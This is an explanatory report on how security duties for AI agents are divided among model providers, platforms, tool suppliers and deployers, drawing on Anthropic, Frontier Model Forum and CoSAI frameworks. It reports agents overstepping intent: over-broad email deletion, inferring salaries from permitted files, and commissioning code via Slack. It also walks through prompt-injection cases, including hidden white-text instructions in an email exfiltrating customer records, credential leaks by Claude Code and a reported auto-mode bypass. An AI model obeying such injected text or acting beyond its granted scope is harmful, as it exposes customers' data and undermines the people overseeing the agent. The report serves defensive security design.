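# Security frameworks for AI agents: who is responsible for which layer, from design to retirement

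## How an agent is built, and what it means to divide responsibility for its security

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with some independence from the person it works for. While a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent plans a step, takes it, checks the result and continues until it finishes the task or needs a human. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that ordinary automation follows a fixed script, while the model inside an agent works out its own way to reach the goal. Not everyone uses the word this way, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term has no settled definition.

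Few businesses build a whole agent themselves. One company trains the model, another sells the software that runs it, others supply the connections to email and databases, and the business that uses the agent decides what it may access. When such an agent leaks data, each of them can plausibly blame another. Published frameworks now divide these security duties for AI, but assigning a duty does little good if the party that holds it lacks the access or information to carry it out.

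### A retailer's support agent

In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer wants an agent to answer customer email. It rents a language model from one company and builds the agent on a second company's platform. A third company sells it a connector, a service that lets the agent look up and change customer records. The retailer's staff set the permissions.

A customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg and asks for the money back. The platform's software combines the retailer's standing instructions, the email and a list of available tools into one long text and sends it to the model. The model can only produce text, so it writes a request to look up the order. The software checks the request against the permissions and passes it to the connector, which returns the order. The software adds the order to the text and runs the model again, and the model proposes a refund of $180.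 The staff have set a rule that a person must approve any refund above $100, so the software holds the refund until a clerk approves it. The refund then goes through, and the model drafts a reply. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu's report for the United Nations University, describes the same cycle in general terms, but also includes saving a record of the run so that someone can resume or audit it later.

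Anthropic calls the four parts of the system the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it context, passes on its tool calls and keeps it running until it finishes. In the example, the platform company supplies most of the harness, but the retailer's instructions and $100 rule are also part of it. A tool is an outside function or service that the agent can call, such as the connector or the email account. The environment is everything the agent runs in and can reach: machines, networks, accounts and data. Other authors divide the system differently. Liu, for example, counts eight layers and treats the choice of model as the lowest layer of the harness.

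The first company is the model provider, the second is the platform provider, and the third supplies a tool. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and decides what it may access. The retailer is also the agent developer because its staff assembled the agent on the platform, though another retailer might have hired a contractor to do that. The people who configure the agent and monitor it day to day are its operators.

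An agent also has a lifecycle, which runs from design through development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. At the design stage, the retailer decides that the agent will handle refunds but not changes of bank details. In development, the retailer's staff write the instructions, connect the tools and test the result. At deployment, customers begin using the agent. Maintenance is the long period afterwards, when the model provider releases a new version, the connector changes and somebody widens a permission to clear a backlog. At retirement, the retailer shuts the agent down, but the agent's login to the customer records keeps working unless somebody cancels it.

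### An email with instructions in it

Now a different email arrives, complaining about a late delivery. Below the complaint is an instruction to fetch the records of the last two hundred customers and send them to an outside address, written in white text on a white background so that a person glancing at the email would miss it. The harness puts the whole email into the same text as the retailer's instructions, and the model requests both actions. The agent has permission to read records and send email because its job requires both, so it sends the customer records to the outside address.

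This attack has been called prompt injection since 2022. The attacker places instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes direct injection, in which a user types the malicious text into the system, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants it in a web page, a document or, as here, an email.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why nobody has fixed prompt injection. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model offers no such separation, because it predicts the next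 token, a small chunk of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with privileges that an outsider can talk into misusing them, and designing the system for when this happens.

Models have become much harder to fool. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) cites July results from a benchmark of indirect attacks, in which an attacker got through within fifteen attempts in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Mythos 5.1, describes it as the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark for such attacks. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in OpenAI's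 own tests, but more often when the attack came through tools or outside content, which is how it would reach the retailer.

For the retailer, though, the number of attempts matters more than the percentage, because anyone can send a shop fifteen thousand emails and only one has to succeed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes often about these attacks, cautions that even after 6,000 failed attempts to hijack an AI assistant, there is no guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. He still would not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. Leaked customer records are a fair example of such damage. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are already developing tools for these attacks.

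Who could have prevented the leak, who could have noticed it, and who could have repaired it are three questions with different answers. They are worth asking separately in any failure of this kind.

Everyone in the example could have done something to prevent it. The model provider can train the model to resist such instructions, which makes it less likely to follow them. The platform provider can build the harness to hold any message that carries customer records to an unfamiliar address until a person approves it, although people who see many such requests tend to approve them without checking. The retailer's strongest defense seems to be least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. David C describes a version of this idea from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose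 text it is processing. An agent reading one customer's email could then see only that customer's orders, so it could not have carried out the instructions in the white paragraph.

But the retailer can only switch on restrictions that the connector offers. If the connector comes with a single key to all the records, the retailer's staff are responsible for limiting access but depend on the company that wrote the connector to make that possible.

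The Frontier Model Forum repeats a practitioners' rule of thumb that three abilities together make data theft much more likely: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The retailer's support agent needs all three for routine work, so the retailer cannot follow one proposal, which is never to give an agent all of them. Of the remedies the Forum suggests for an email agent, reading only messages from trusted senders is useless to a shop that wants new customers. Narrower access to data and a list of approved recipients are more promising, though the list will take some care to design because it must include every customer who writes in.

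The party that holds the evidence of an attack often cannot interpret it. The connector company can see two hundred lookups arrive in a minute, but it may not know whether the retailer is running a stocktake. If the model provider runs the model on its own servers, the white paragraph passes through them, but nothing on those servers shows whether the outside address belongs to a thief or to the retailer's accountant. The retailer would know at once if it looked at the evidence. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call, and following up failed calls in particular, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. In the example, the platform provider holds those logs, so the advice helps the retailer only if its contract gives it access to them.

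Repair means fixing the weakness and dealing with the loss. The retailer can cancel the connector's key within minutes and write to the two hundred customers, but nobody can take back the records. The connector company can add finer permissions. The model provider can train its next version to resist this trick, but that takes longer and again only makes the trick less likely to work.

The Forum assigns tasks to deployers and to "developers", by which it means the makers of the underlying models, and it discusses the choices that users make. It defines the suppliers of tools and harnesses but assigns them no tasks, which leaves two of the four companies in the retailer's case without any.

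### How cloud computing divides the work

Cloud computing, in which customers rent computing from a provider over a network, faced a similar problem years earlier. The industry responded with the shared responsibility model, a published division of security duties between a provider and its customers. The model rests on a distinction between three types of service. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards institute NIST, set out these types and defined each by what the customer controls.

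With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents processing power, storage and networks, and chooses what to run on them, including the operating system. With platform as a service, the provider runs the operating system and the customer supplies its own application. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application, such as web-based email, and controls little beyond some settings.

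Whoever controls a part of the system is responsible for securing it. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a customer who rents a virtual machine must patch its operating system, while a customer who only stores files in the S3 service leaves the operating system to AWS. AWS calls its own share security "of" the cloud and the customer's share security "in" the cloud. The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) describes the division for all three types of cloud service. The provider always secures the hardware. On a platform it also secures the operating system and the platform software, and with finished software it secures the application as well. The customer's share shrinks each time but never disappears, and typically still includes their data, their accounts and the rules about who gets access.

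Even this arrangement has gaps. The NSA warns that customers often assume the provider is protecting things that it is not. Providers have no duty to detect an intrusion that exploits a customer's mistake. Customers usually cannot test the provider's underlying systems, so they depend on outside assessments.

The model also shows how easily responsibility, accountability and liability are confused. The responsible party does the work, and the accountable party answers for the result. An employee who sets the support agent's permissions is responsible for them, but the retailer's head of customer service may be accountable for what follows, even without having touched the settings. The NSA describes both provider and customer as "accountable" for securing the cloud, then lists who does which tasks, which is responsibility in the narrower sense. Legal liability is a separate matter of who must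 pay or face a penalty under the law or a contract, and a framework can name a party as accountable without making it liable. A retailer might owe its customers compensation for a flaw in the connector, while its contract with the connector company caps what it can recover.

### Why the division strains with agents

The cloud model assumes that the provider's part can be separated from the customer's, and that each side can secure its own. In an agent, however, the parts influence one another through language. A connector's reply enters the text from which the model works out its next step, so a compromised tool can do harm as software and also carry a prompt injection, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. The injection need not come from a criminal. The Hacker News, in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), reported in December that Alibaba's cloud business had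 been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were part of its measures against abuse, and the company says it will stop. A customer could have secured its own part and still have had its agent exposed to a supplier's injected prompts.

Agents' behaviour also makes responsibility harder to divide. The NSA remarks that cloud platforms "do what they're told", so it is fair to blame a customer for a bad setting. Liu contrasts agents with an older kind of AI workflow, in which a developer scripts every step and calls the model at fixed points. With an agent, the developer sets the conditions and the model picks the steps. Nobody at the retailer told the agent to send out two hundred records, and no test before launch could have covered every email a stranger might write. Agents can also fail without an attacker. Liu calculates that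 if each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, only about 37% of hundred-step runs finish without a failure.

This makes it hard to assign fault. In the retailer's leak, each party could truthfully say that its part had worked as described. The model failed at a rate its maker may have published, the harness passed on a call that the permissions allowed, the connector answered a valid request, and the staff had granted the access the job required.

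Finally, a component can become unsafe after it has been approved. Liu gives the example of axios, a software package that developers download roughly 100 million times a week. In March 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's account and released versions with one extra component, which installed a program for controlling the victim's machine remotely. The attacker did not change axios's own code. Coding agents routinely install packages like this and, as Liu observes, do not read the changelog first.

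Buyers of downloaded software can keep using the version they tested, but the retailer's connector runs on the connector company's machines, and the agent calls whatever version is running there that day. Cloud customers face a milder form of this problem, since the NSA warns that a provider's updates can weaken security. With an agent, the supplier can also rewrite the description of what the tool is for and when the model should use it. The staff who approved the connector may have no way of learning that the description has since changed.

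## Anthropic's four layers: why the model alone does not settle security

In a 9 March submission to NIST, which had asked for comments on securing agents, Anthropic (2026) complains that companies checking an agent's security often test only how well the model resists attack. It argues that the model, the tools, the harness and the environment all shape what an agent can do, and that the last two determine how bad a failure gets. A month later, it presented the same four layers to a wider audience in *Trustworthy agents in practice*. Anthropic both trains models and sells finished agents, so it has first-hand experience of every layer and a financial interest in which ones regulators examine.

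### What each layer can catch

The model layer consists of what the provider has trained into the model, plus classifiers that scan text for signs of an attack. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is unsure what the user wants, and a model can also learn to flag steps that are hard to undo. In the retailer's case, such a model might have stopped before sending two hundred customer records to a stranger. But Anthropic acknowledges that this layer is limited, because the model often cannot tell how serious an action is. Deleting a database table is routine on a test copy but disastrous on the live one, and the two may look alike in the text the model receives.

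The model is also weak against harmful instructions from its own user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude, which had no reason to distrust the employee, sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

At the tool layer, the deployer chooses which tools the agent gets and how much access each one provides. For example, the deployer can restrict whom a payment agent is able to pay. Limits like this still work after an attacker has fooled the model, but they do not prevent misuse of the access that remains, and Anthropic calls current protocols' support for them "uneven". A trustworthy tool can also deliver untrustworthy content, as when a connector that has passed every check fetches a poisoned document.

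Every action passes through the harness, so it is the natural place for logs and automated checks. In principle, these can catch a suspicious sequence of steps that each look innocent. They are less useful after an attack. Anthropic points out that once a poisoned document has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

The environment sets hard limits on which files the agent can open and where it can send data. A common method is a sandbox, a closed-off space in which a program runs without access to anything outside. These limits hold whatever the model attempts, so they can stop what the other layers let through, but they cannot distinguish good from bad uses of an open route. Outsiders reported to Anthropic that a malicious file could get Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to send a user's files to an attacker through Anthropic's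 own service, an approved destination that Cowork needs in order to run. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly," but the data left anyway. Cowork's isolation also kept out the security software that corporate customers use to monitor their machines, so the people best placed to notice trouble could not see what was happening inside.

### The same mistake with different consequences

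Suppose the retailer runs two support agents on the same model. The first can open only the orders of the customer who wrote in and can reply only to that customer. The second can read every record and write to any address. Both receive the email with the hidden white paragraph, and it manipulates the model in both cases, but the thief gets nothing from the first agent and two hundred records from the second. Anthropic notes that the same failure can have different consequences, and concludes that deployers should worry less about whether someone can compromise the model and more about how much damage would follow. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) made much the same point in its own submission that day, warning that unsafe configuration can turn a local manipulation into a wider breach.

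This seems right as a claim about the worst case, but a business also cares how often the worst case happens. The expected loss is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it does, and the model strongly affects the chance. A better model adds little when the environment limits the damage to one customer's order, but it is one of the few improvements left when the agent needs access to everything, because the damage is then more or less fixed. Anthropic concedes that an agent built for any task a user might bring needs broad access, and that other layers must then provide more of the protection.

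Li, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that agents often need broad access to be useful, including files, databases, login credentials and the power to make transactions. They are wary of the obvious remedy, finer permissions, because somebody has to write, check and maintain the rules. They would start from roles, as companies do for employees, and add a limit on the total risk an agent may run up. Their paper is a version of the submission to NIST by Perplexity, whose agents have millions of users.

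They also consider a more ambitious design, called CaMeL, in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone and a second model, which cannot use tools, reads the untrusted material. This prevents malicious instructions in an email from changing the plan. But somebody must define the legitimate plans in advance, which is hard when users keep asking for new things.

Li and colleagues insist on at least one layer of ordinary code that enforces the same limits whatever the model writes, such as a list of permitted actions or a cap on how many the agent may take. This helps even when the agent has broad access. The retailer's agent may need access to any customer's record, but it never needs to open two hundred because of one email. A cap of five lookups per email would have left the agent useful and kept 195 of those records from the thief.

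Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes an agent that Anthropic's security staff built to help with incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack, the workplace chat service, and draft documents. The worst outcome the team could think of was that it might post some mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel. In November 2025 they moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During a later incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived and asked another agent, over Slack, to write the fix. A person still reviewed the code before it went live.

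Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, concludes that companies should limit access and actions rather than rely on what today's model seems able to do. The advice is sound, but this case makes the layers look less separate. Permission to post in Slack also allowed the model to commission code from another agent, and nobody had noticed until a more capable model did it. A deployer who assesses the possible damage only at launch can therefore miss what a newer model could do with the same permissions.

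### Harm without an attacker

Nobody attacked Clinton's agent, it broke no rule, and the result happened to be welcome. Anthropic also gives examples with unwelcome results. In one, a user tells an agent to delete last month's emails and the emails from a certain person. The user means that person's emails from last month, but the agent deletes everything from the month and everything the person ever sent. Many people would have read the request the same way. In another example, a company bars an agent from its personnel system, but the agent works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it had permission to read.

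Anthropic claims that NIST's existing documents have no category for such failures. NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning leaves out failures that no adversary caused, and its guide to misuse covers only deliberate misuse. A draft on generative AI listed badly specified goals as a risk, but the final version dropped it. The guide to incident response defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", and each of its seven examples begins with an attacker. An agent using access that its user granted arguably has that authority. Security staff who follow this guidance look for stolen passwords and strange network traffic, and they would find neither when an agent fails this way.

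The claim is a little too strong. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) quotes NIST's own request, which lists three kinds of risk, including that "uncompromised models" may behave in ways that threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity. So NIST had noticed the problem, even if its published guidance did not yet address it. The email deletion also fits those traditional terms well enough, since the user can no longer access the emails. The salaries are the harder example, because nobody breached confidentiality by the technical definition, even though the employees will still feel wronged.

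Agents can also fail simply because they are unreliable. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times. The same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next, and rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the result. Larger models were sometimes less consistent because they had more ways to approach a task. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so current ones may do better, but reliability had improved only marginally over the period while accuracy rose steadily.

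These failures are a problem for Anthropic's own argument, because the layers it relies on most are the worst at detecting harm within granted permissions, which the company calls "the central case" for agents that take consequential actions. A sandbox does not stop an agent from reading a file it is allowed to read. The deployer could close off the shared storage, but only after anticipating the salary trick. Otherwise the defence is a model that hesitates or a person who checks. For deletions, at least, an undo function is an easier remedy, and the Princeton researchers consider it especially important where no human checks the work.

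### What a person's approval is worth

Research for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude stops to check what the user wants on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than double its rate in the simplest. The research drew on 500,000 Claude Code sessions, which Claude itself classified because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading them. The result suggests that the model has some sense of when a task is too hard for it but, as the researchers acknowledge, does not show that it stops at the right moments. Showing that would require counting the times it should have asked and didn't.

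Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, treats "just 16.4%" as a sign that human oversight has failed. But nobody knows what the right percentage would be, and an agent that asked on every turn would be useless.

The worry about people is that they will get used to approving requests without checking them, which Anthropic calls consent fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped checking, since they would also approve nearly everything if nearly all the requests were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which may mean that they pay more attention to plans, or only that they have stronger opinions about them.

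For better evidence, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, which is consistent with fatigue. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default on most Claude Code subscriptions. The gap is very large, even considering that the testers had less reason to be careful than a developer with a live database and that Anthropic had a product decision to justify.

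Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constantly clicking through permission prompts, but notes that it misses 11%. He would rather run agents without access to anything harmful. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models with the check on. Within weeks, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that Rehberger says works 80% of the time.

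Experienced users seem to replace approving each action with watching Claude work. In the autonomy study, new users let Claude run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic tells NIST that oversight has shifted rather than decreased. This is plausible for programming, where users can test the result before anything depends on it. Watching would not have helped the retailer, because its customer records leaked as soon as the email was sent.

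### Who owns each layer

Anthropic does not assign owners to the four layers in either of its two documents, although commentators have read such a division into them. In the April paper it writes only that security depends on "choices made by every party involved", and its March submission loosely divides tasks between model developers and deployers. Pik, of the security company Backslash, assigns the model to its provider and the other three layers to the organisation that deploys the agent, and attributes this division to Anthropic. Backslash sells products for those three layers. NHIMG's *Anthropic's shared responsibility model reframes AI agent governance* also presents the four layers as layers of responsibility.

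Pik's division roughly fits a company that rents a model and builds everything else. It does not fit the retailer, whose harness came largely from the platform company and whose connector runs on someone else's machines. It also does not fit Claude Code, where Anthropic supplies the harness. Anthropic's March document defines the harness as the software that runs the model in a loop, while its April document defines it as the instructions and guardrails the model works under. In the retailer's case, the platform company wrote the software and the retailer wrote the instructions, so who owns the harness depends on the definition.

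Model providers also have a limited view of the agents their customers build. When customers build agents on Claude, Anthropic can examine individual tool calls but cannot reliably group them into sessions, and it cannot tell whether a person later checks the work. A rule that made the provider responsible for the whole agent would require it to monitor activity it can only partly see.

Anthropic can be precise about who is responsible for what when it writes about a particular product. Its *Security model*, a documentation page for customers who run an agent's sandbox on their own systems, has a list headed "What you own". The customer is responsible for the sandbox's software, its outbound network traffic and the storage of keys, while Anthropic protects the work queue and keeps customers isolated from one another. A second list covers what Anthropic cannot do, such as tell when a customer's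 key has leaked. Each party is responsible for what it can control, as is mostly the case in cloud computing, because there is a clear boundary between the two companies' machines.

Clinton's rule for accountability inside a company is that an employee who uses an agent at the keyboard, with their own login, is responsible for the outcome. Responsibility is less clear when the agent uses that employee's identity in systems the employee is not watching.

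The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to a general principle in its June brief, which calls security a shared responsibility and argues that guidance should address each party about the layers it directly controls. The Forum's layers are the model, the guardrails and design choices around it, the harness, and the tools. It has no separate layer for the environment and counts sandboxes as guardrails. The Forum also groups the harness with the model as a source of unpredictable failures, whereas Anthropic groups it with the environment as a limit on damage. A harness can be both, because it enforces fixed rules and also manages the agent's memory, where a planted instruction can remain after the attack ends.

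The Frontier Model Forum shares Anthropic's doubts about approval and warns that clicking through requests may create "the illusion of oversight". Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent views would be, because the Forum's brief cites Anthropic's submission and in places repeats it almost word for word.

### Fixed rules and measured results

Anthropic asks NIST to favour measurement and information-sharing over "prescriptive technical mandates". If NIST does write product standards, the company wants a clear explanation of what they would add to model standards.

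Anthropic has an interest in this because it sells the products that such rules would govern, and because an emphasis on the environment draws attention to what customers configure. But Anthropic would also bear some of the burden, since government tests would cover its models, and it supplies the harness and often the environment in its own products. The experiment with the testers also gives its position some support, because a rule that a person must approve every action would have required a control that caught about one in seven dangerous commands.

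However, one bad rule is not a reason to reject all rules, and the other submissions suggest better ones. Li and colleagues ask NIST for a reference design with layered defences, which practitioners could use as a checklist when they build and audit agents. Perplexity also sells agents, so selling agents does not by itself make a company reluctant to accept detailed guidance. Li and colleagues make only one firm demand, a layer of ordinary code, and companies could still choose how to build it if NIST made it a rule.

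Researchers at Princeton University suggest that organisations set minimum reliability scores an agent must meet before it leaves testing, repeat the tests at intervals because newer models are not always more reliable, and report incidents as the aviation industry does. They compare this to aircraft certification. A minimum score sets the result an agent must achieve and leaves the design open, so Anthropic's fear of freezing an immature technology hardly applies. Anthropic would accept "measurement expectations" in regulation where appropriate.

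It is less clear who could run the tests. The Princeton researchers assign them to whoever deploys the agent. The retailer, a furniture shop, would have to run each kind of refund request several times, reword it, simulate a broken connector, and repeat all of this whenever the model provider ships an update. The shop is unlikely to employ anyone who can do this. The platform company may have someone who can, but it does not know the shop's refund policy. Anthropic observes that realistic security tests currently require custom engineering every time, so they rarely happen.

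## The CoSAI framework: one accountable party for each component

Anthropic described its four layers but did not say who is responsible for each. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose technical steering committee has a co-chair from Anthropic, has tried to assign that responsibility. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May, divides an AI system into components and calls for "exactly one accountable party per component".

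CoSAI is a project of OASIS, a standards body, but it did not issue the framework as a standard, and nobody has to follow it. The contributors and reviewers include staff of Cisco, Intel, Meta, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell. Several others give only a private address, and nobody lists a hospital, bank or shop as an employer. Suppliers therefore had a lot of influence over what the framework makes suppliers responsible for, which may have affected the duties it assigns to their customers.

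The idea began as a short proposal, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, with only three parties: customers, service providers and model providers. Its proposers expected the writing to take a week or two, but it took about a year, according to the announcement by CoSAI (2026). They also asked whether the idea was too opinionated or too complex to implement, and whether the ecosystem to support it existed yet.

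### Five layers and eight roles

CoSAI's framework has five layers, while earlier models of shared responsibility for AI, including Microsoft's, have three. The top layer, business and usage, covers the regulations of an organisation's industry and the organisation's decisions about what AI may do. The information layer covers the model's training data, the data an agent can reach, and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. The application layer is the product someone builds on a model, including its tools and their permissions. The platform layer hosts and runs models and agents. In the bottom layer, the model provider trains, tests and documents the model.

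CoSAI's top two layers have no counterpart in Anthropic's scheme, and CoSAI has no separate layer for the harness, the tools or the environment. In the retailer's agent, the standing instructions and the $100 rule belong to the application layer, and the platform company's software for running the agent probably belongs to the platform layer. This division is an improvement for a framework about ownership because it splits the harness roughly where the retailer and the platform company do.

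CoSAI then names eight roles. Four of them supply technology: model providers; companies that serve models to users; AI platform providers, which supply computers and networks; and agentic providers, which make the software for building and running agents. Data providers supply data, and application developers build products from the technology and data. The last two roles, users and the governance staff who set and enforce the rules, are on the customer's side.

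One organisation can hold several roles. The retailer is an application developer and also employs the governance staff. The platform company is an agentic provider, but the connector company fits none of the roles well. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for the component that covers plugins and data connections, so the retailer would be responsible for a connector it cannot change. The retailer could have refused a connector that comes with a single key to every record, but only at the design stage, before the shop depended on it.

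CoSAI assigns tasks by adapting RACI, a project management method that marks who is responsible for a task, who is accountable, whom to consult and whom to inform. CoSAI replaces the last two categories with "support" and "not involved". Its tables have at most five columns for the eight roles, so data providers and companies that serve models have no column of their own.

### What the customer takes on

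The customer's share depends on what it buys. CoSAI extends the cloud industry's three types of service to four by adding one for agents. A customer can use a finished application such as ChatGPT, build on an AI platform such as Amazon's Bedrock, build on an agent platform such as CrewAI Enterprise, or run everything itself on rented infrastructure. This is the customer's part in each layer:

| Layer | Finished application | AI platform | Agent platform | Rented infrastructure |
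|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
| Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Model provider | Not applicable | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned |

The table uses "shared" for such different divisions of work that most of the differences are lost. It applies the label to the application layer of both finished applications and AI platforms, although the customer configures a finished application and writes its business rules, but on a platform must design the application, build its safety systems and secure its connections. CoSAI's detailed lists are more useful. Under these lists, the customer of an agent platform defines the agent's workflows and limits, chooses its tools and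 decides when a person must step in. The provider supplies the engine that runs the agent, the catalogue of tools and the controls people use to intervene.

CoSAI's table also has a row for the provider in each layer, and all twenty entries in those rows read "provider-managed". CoSAI uses this term to mean that the provider owns and operates the layer, and "customer-owned" to mean that the customer has full accountability. If a company runs an open model on rented servers, both the company and the server provider would therefore own the application. The detailed lists don't have this contradiction, because in them the infrastructure provider is responsible only for the computers, storage, networks and the separation between customers. Readers would do best to rely on the lists and ignore the provider rows.

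Even choosing the right column takes some judgement. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) applies the framework to Claude and classes Bedrock as infrastructure, although CoSAI lists it as an AI platform. Under infrastructure, the customer would be responsible for running the model, which customers cannot do on Bedrock. Chuvala, a security consultant, sensibly assigns that job to Amazon instead.

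### Who answers when a chatbot leaks personal data

In CoSAI's main example, which closely resembles the retailer's leak, a prompt injection gets past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties.

The model provider answers for how easily an injected instruction can fool the base model, and it must also document the weaknesses it knows about. Since nobody can yet make a model immune to prompt injection, the provider can only be accountable for how often such attacks succeed. The documentation requirement is more practical, because a customer can check whether the documentation exists before building anything.

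The platform provider is responsible for protections such as keeping different customers' processes apart. This would stop someone who had hijacked one shop's chatbot from reaching another shop's data. That separation would not have helped here, because the chatbot took the data from a database it was supposed to use.

The application developer is responsible for the guardrails, input checks, and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The developer rightly bears most of the responsibility, because it can limit access in ordinary code that instructions in an email can't override.

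The deploying organisation is responsible for classifying the data, defining which data the chatbot may access and having a procedure for incidents. These duties come close to the developer's. Suppose a contractor built the chatbot and connected it to every customer record, and the shop had never said which records were confidential. CoSAI could argue that defining access and enforcing it are separate activities with separate owners, but that works only if the shop wrote a definition down. Without one, the shop failed first, although a competent contractor would have asked which records the chatbot was allowed to access.

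CoSAI explains in its announcement that the response to such an attack often stalls because nobody has clear authority over detection, containment and remediation. The example mostly divides up responsibility for prevention, though. The framework's appendix includes the question of who handles detection and containment after this same attack, but as a sample prompt for readers to give an AI model together with the framework, and CoSAI does not print an answer. The nearest thing to one is a general duty on the customer's governance staff to plan for incidents and assign accountability for them.

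The appendix also has a table showing who is accountable for each kind of text the model reads. On a platform, the customer is accountable for what users type and for the standing instructions, the agentic provider for the text that directs planning and tool calls, and the model provider for built-in safety instructions. The entry for retrieved documents is "Shared". Attackers plant indirect injections in these documents, so the table names no single accountable party where the customer most needs one. It is also unclear whether the retailer's poisoned email counts as user input or as a retrieved document, since one of the retailer's customers wrote it but the agent fetched it from a mailbox.

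### Autonomy and the power to stop an agent

CoSAI grades agents from L0 to L5, adapting the car industry's scale for self-driving. As the level rises, accountability for the agent's behaviour moves from the user towards the suppliers.

| Level | What people do | CoSAI's example | Who answers for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carry out every action themselves | Search | User or organisation |
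| L1 | Start each action | Code completion | User or organisation |
| L2 | Approve plans | Document drafting | Application developer |
| L3 | Monitor actively | Automated testing | Application developer |
| L4 | Handle exceptions | Scheduled reports | Developer and agentic provider |
| L5 | Review afterwards | Research agents | Developer and agentic provider |

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A person who starts every action controls what happens, and when nobody at the deployer sees an action beforehand, control lies with whoever built the limits. At L2, the developer answers for the result even though a person has approved the plan. An approval may not amount to much control, which would help justify this arrangement. Anthropic's hired testers let through most of the dangerous commands put in front of them.

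CoSAI has the deployer classify its own agents, so the deployer's decisions can increase its suppliers' responsibility. If the retailer raises its approval limit from $100 to $500, more refunds go through without review and the suppliers answer for more of the agent's behaviour, although neither supplier made the decision. CoSAI partly guards against this by keeping the organisation accountable for the boundaries of the agent's work and the rules on intervention. The retailer and its suppliers could still disagree over whether a bad refund was caused by the agent's behaviour or by the boundaries set for it.

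An agent can also be at several levels at once. The retailer's agent is at L2 for large refunds, which a clerk approves, and at L3 or L4 for small ones. Classifying each kind of action would make more sense than classifying the agent as a whole. A contract that uses these labels should define them, because CoSAI also uses L1 to L5 for its five layers, so "L4" can mean either an agent that people supervise only by exception or the platform layer.

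CoSAI requires that people be able to intervene immediately in any autonomous agent. Developers must build the means to do so, while the deploying organisation sets the policy and trains its staff. An example table has five tiers of intervention:

- T1: software gives the agent a mild correction after a minor breach.
- T2: operations staff redirect an agent that is nearing a boundary, within five minutes.
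- T3: senior operations staff pause it after a breach of policy, within one minute.
- T4: an incident commander halts it after a safety violation, within ten seconds.
- T5: the security chief or another executive shuts it down at once in the face of "existential risk", a term CoSAI does not define here.

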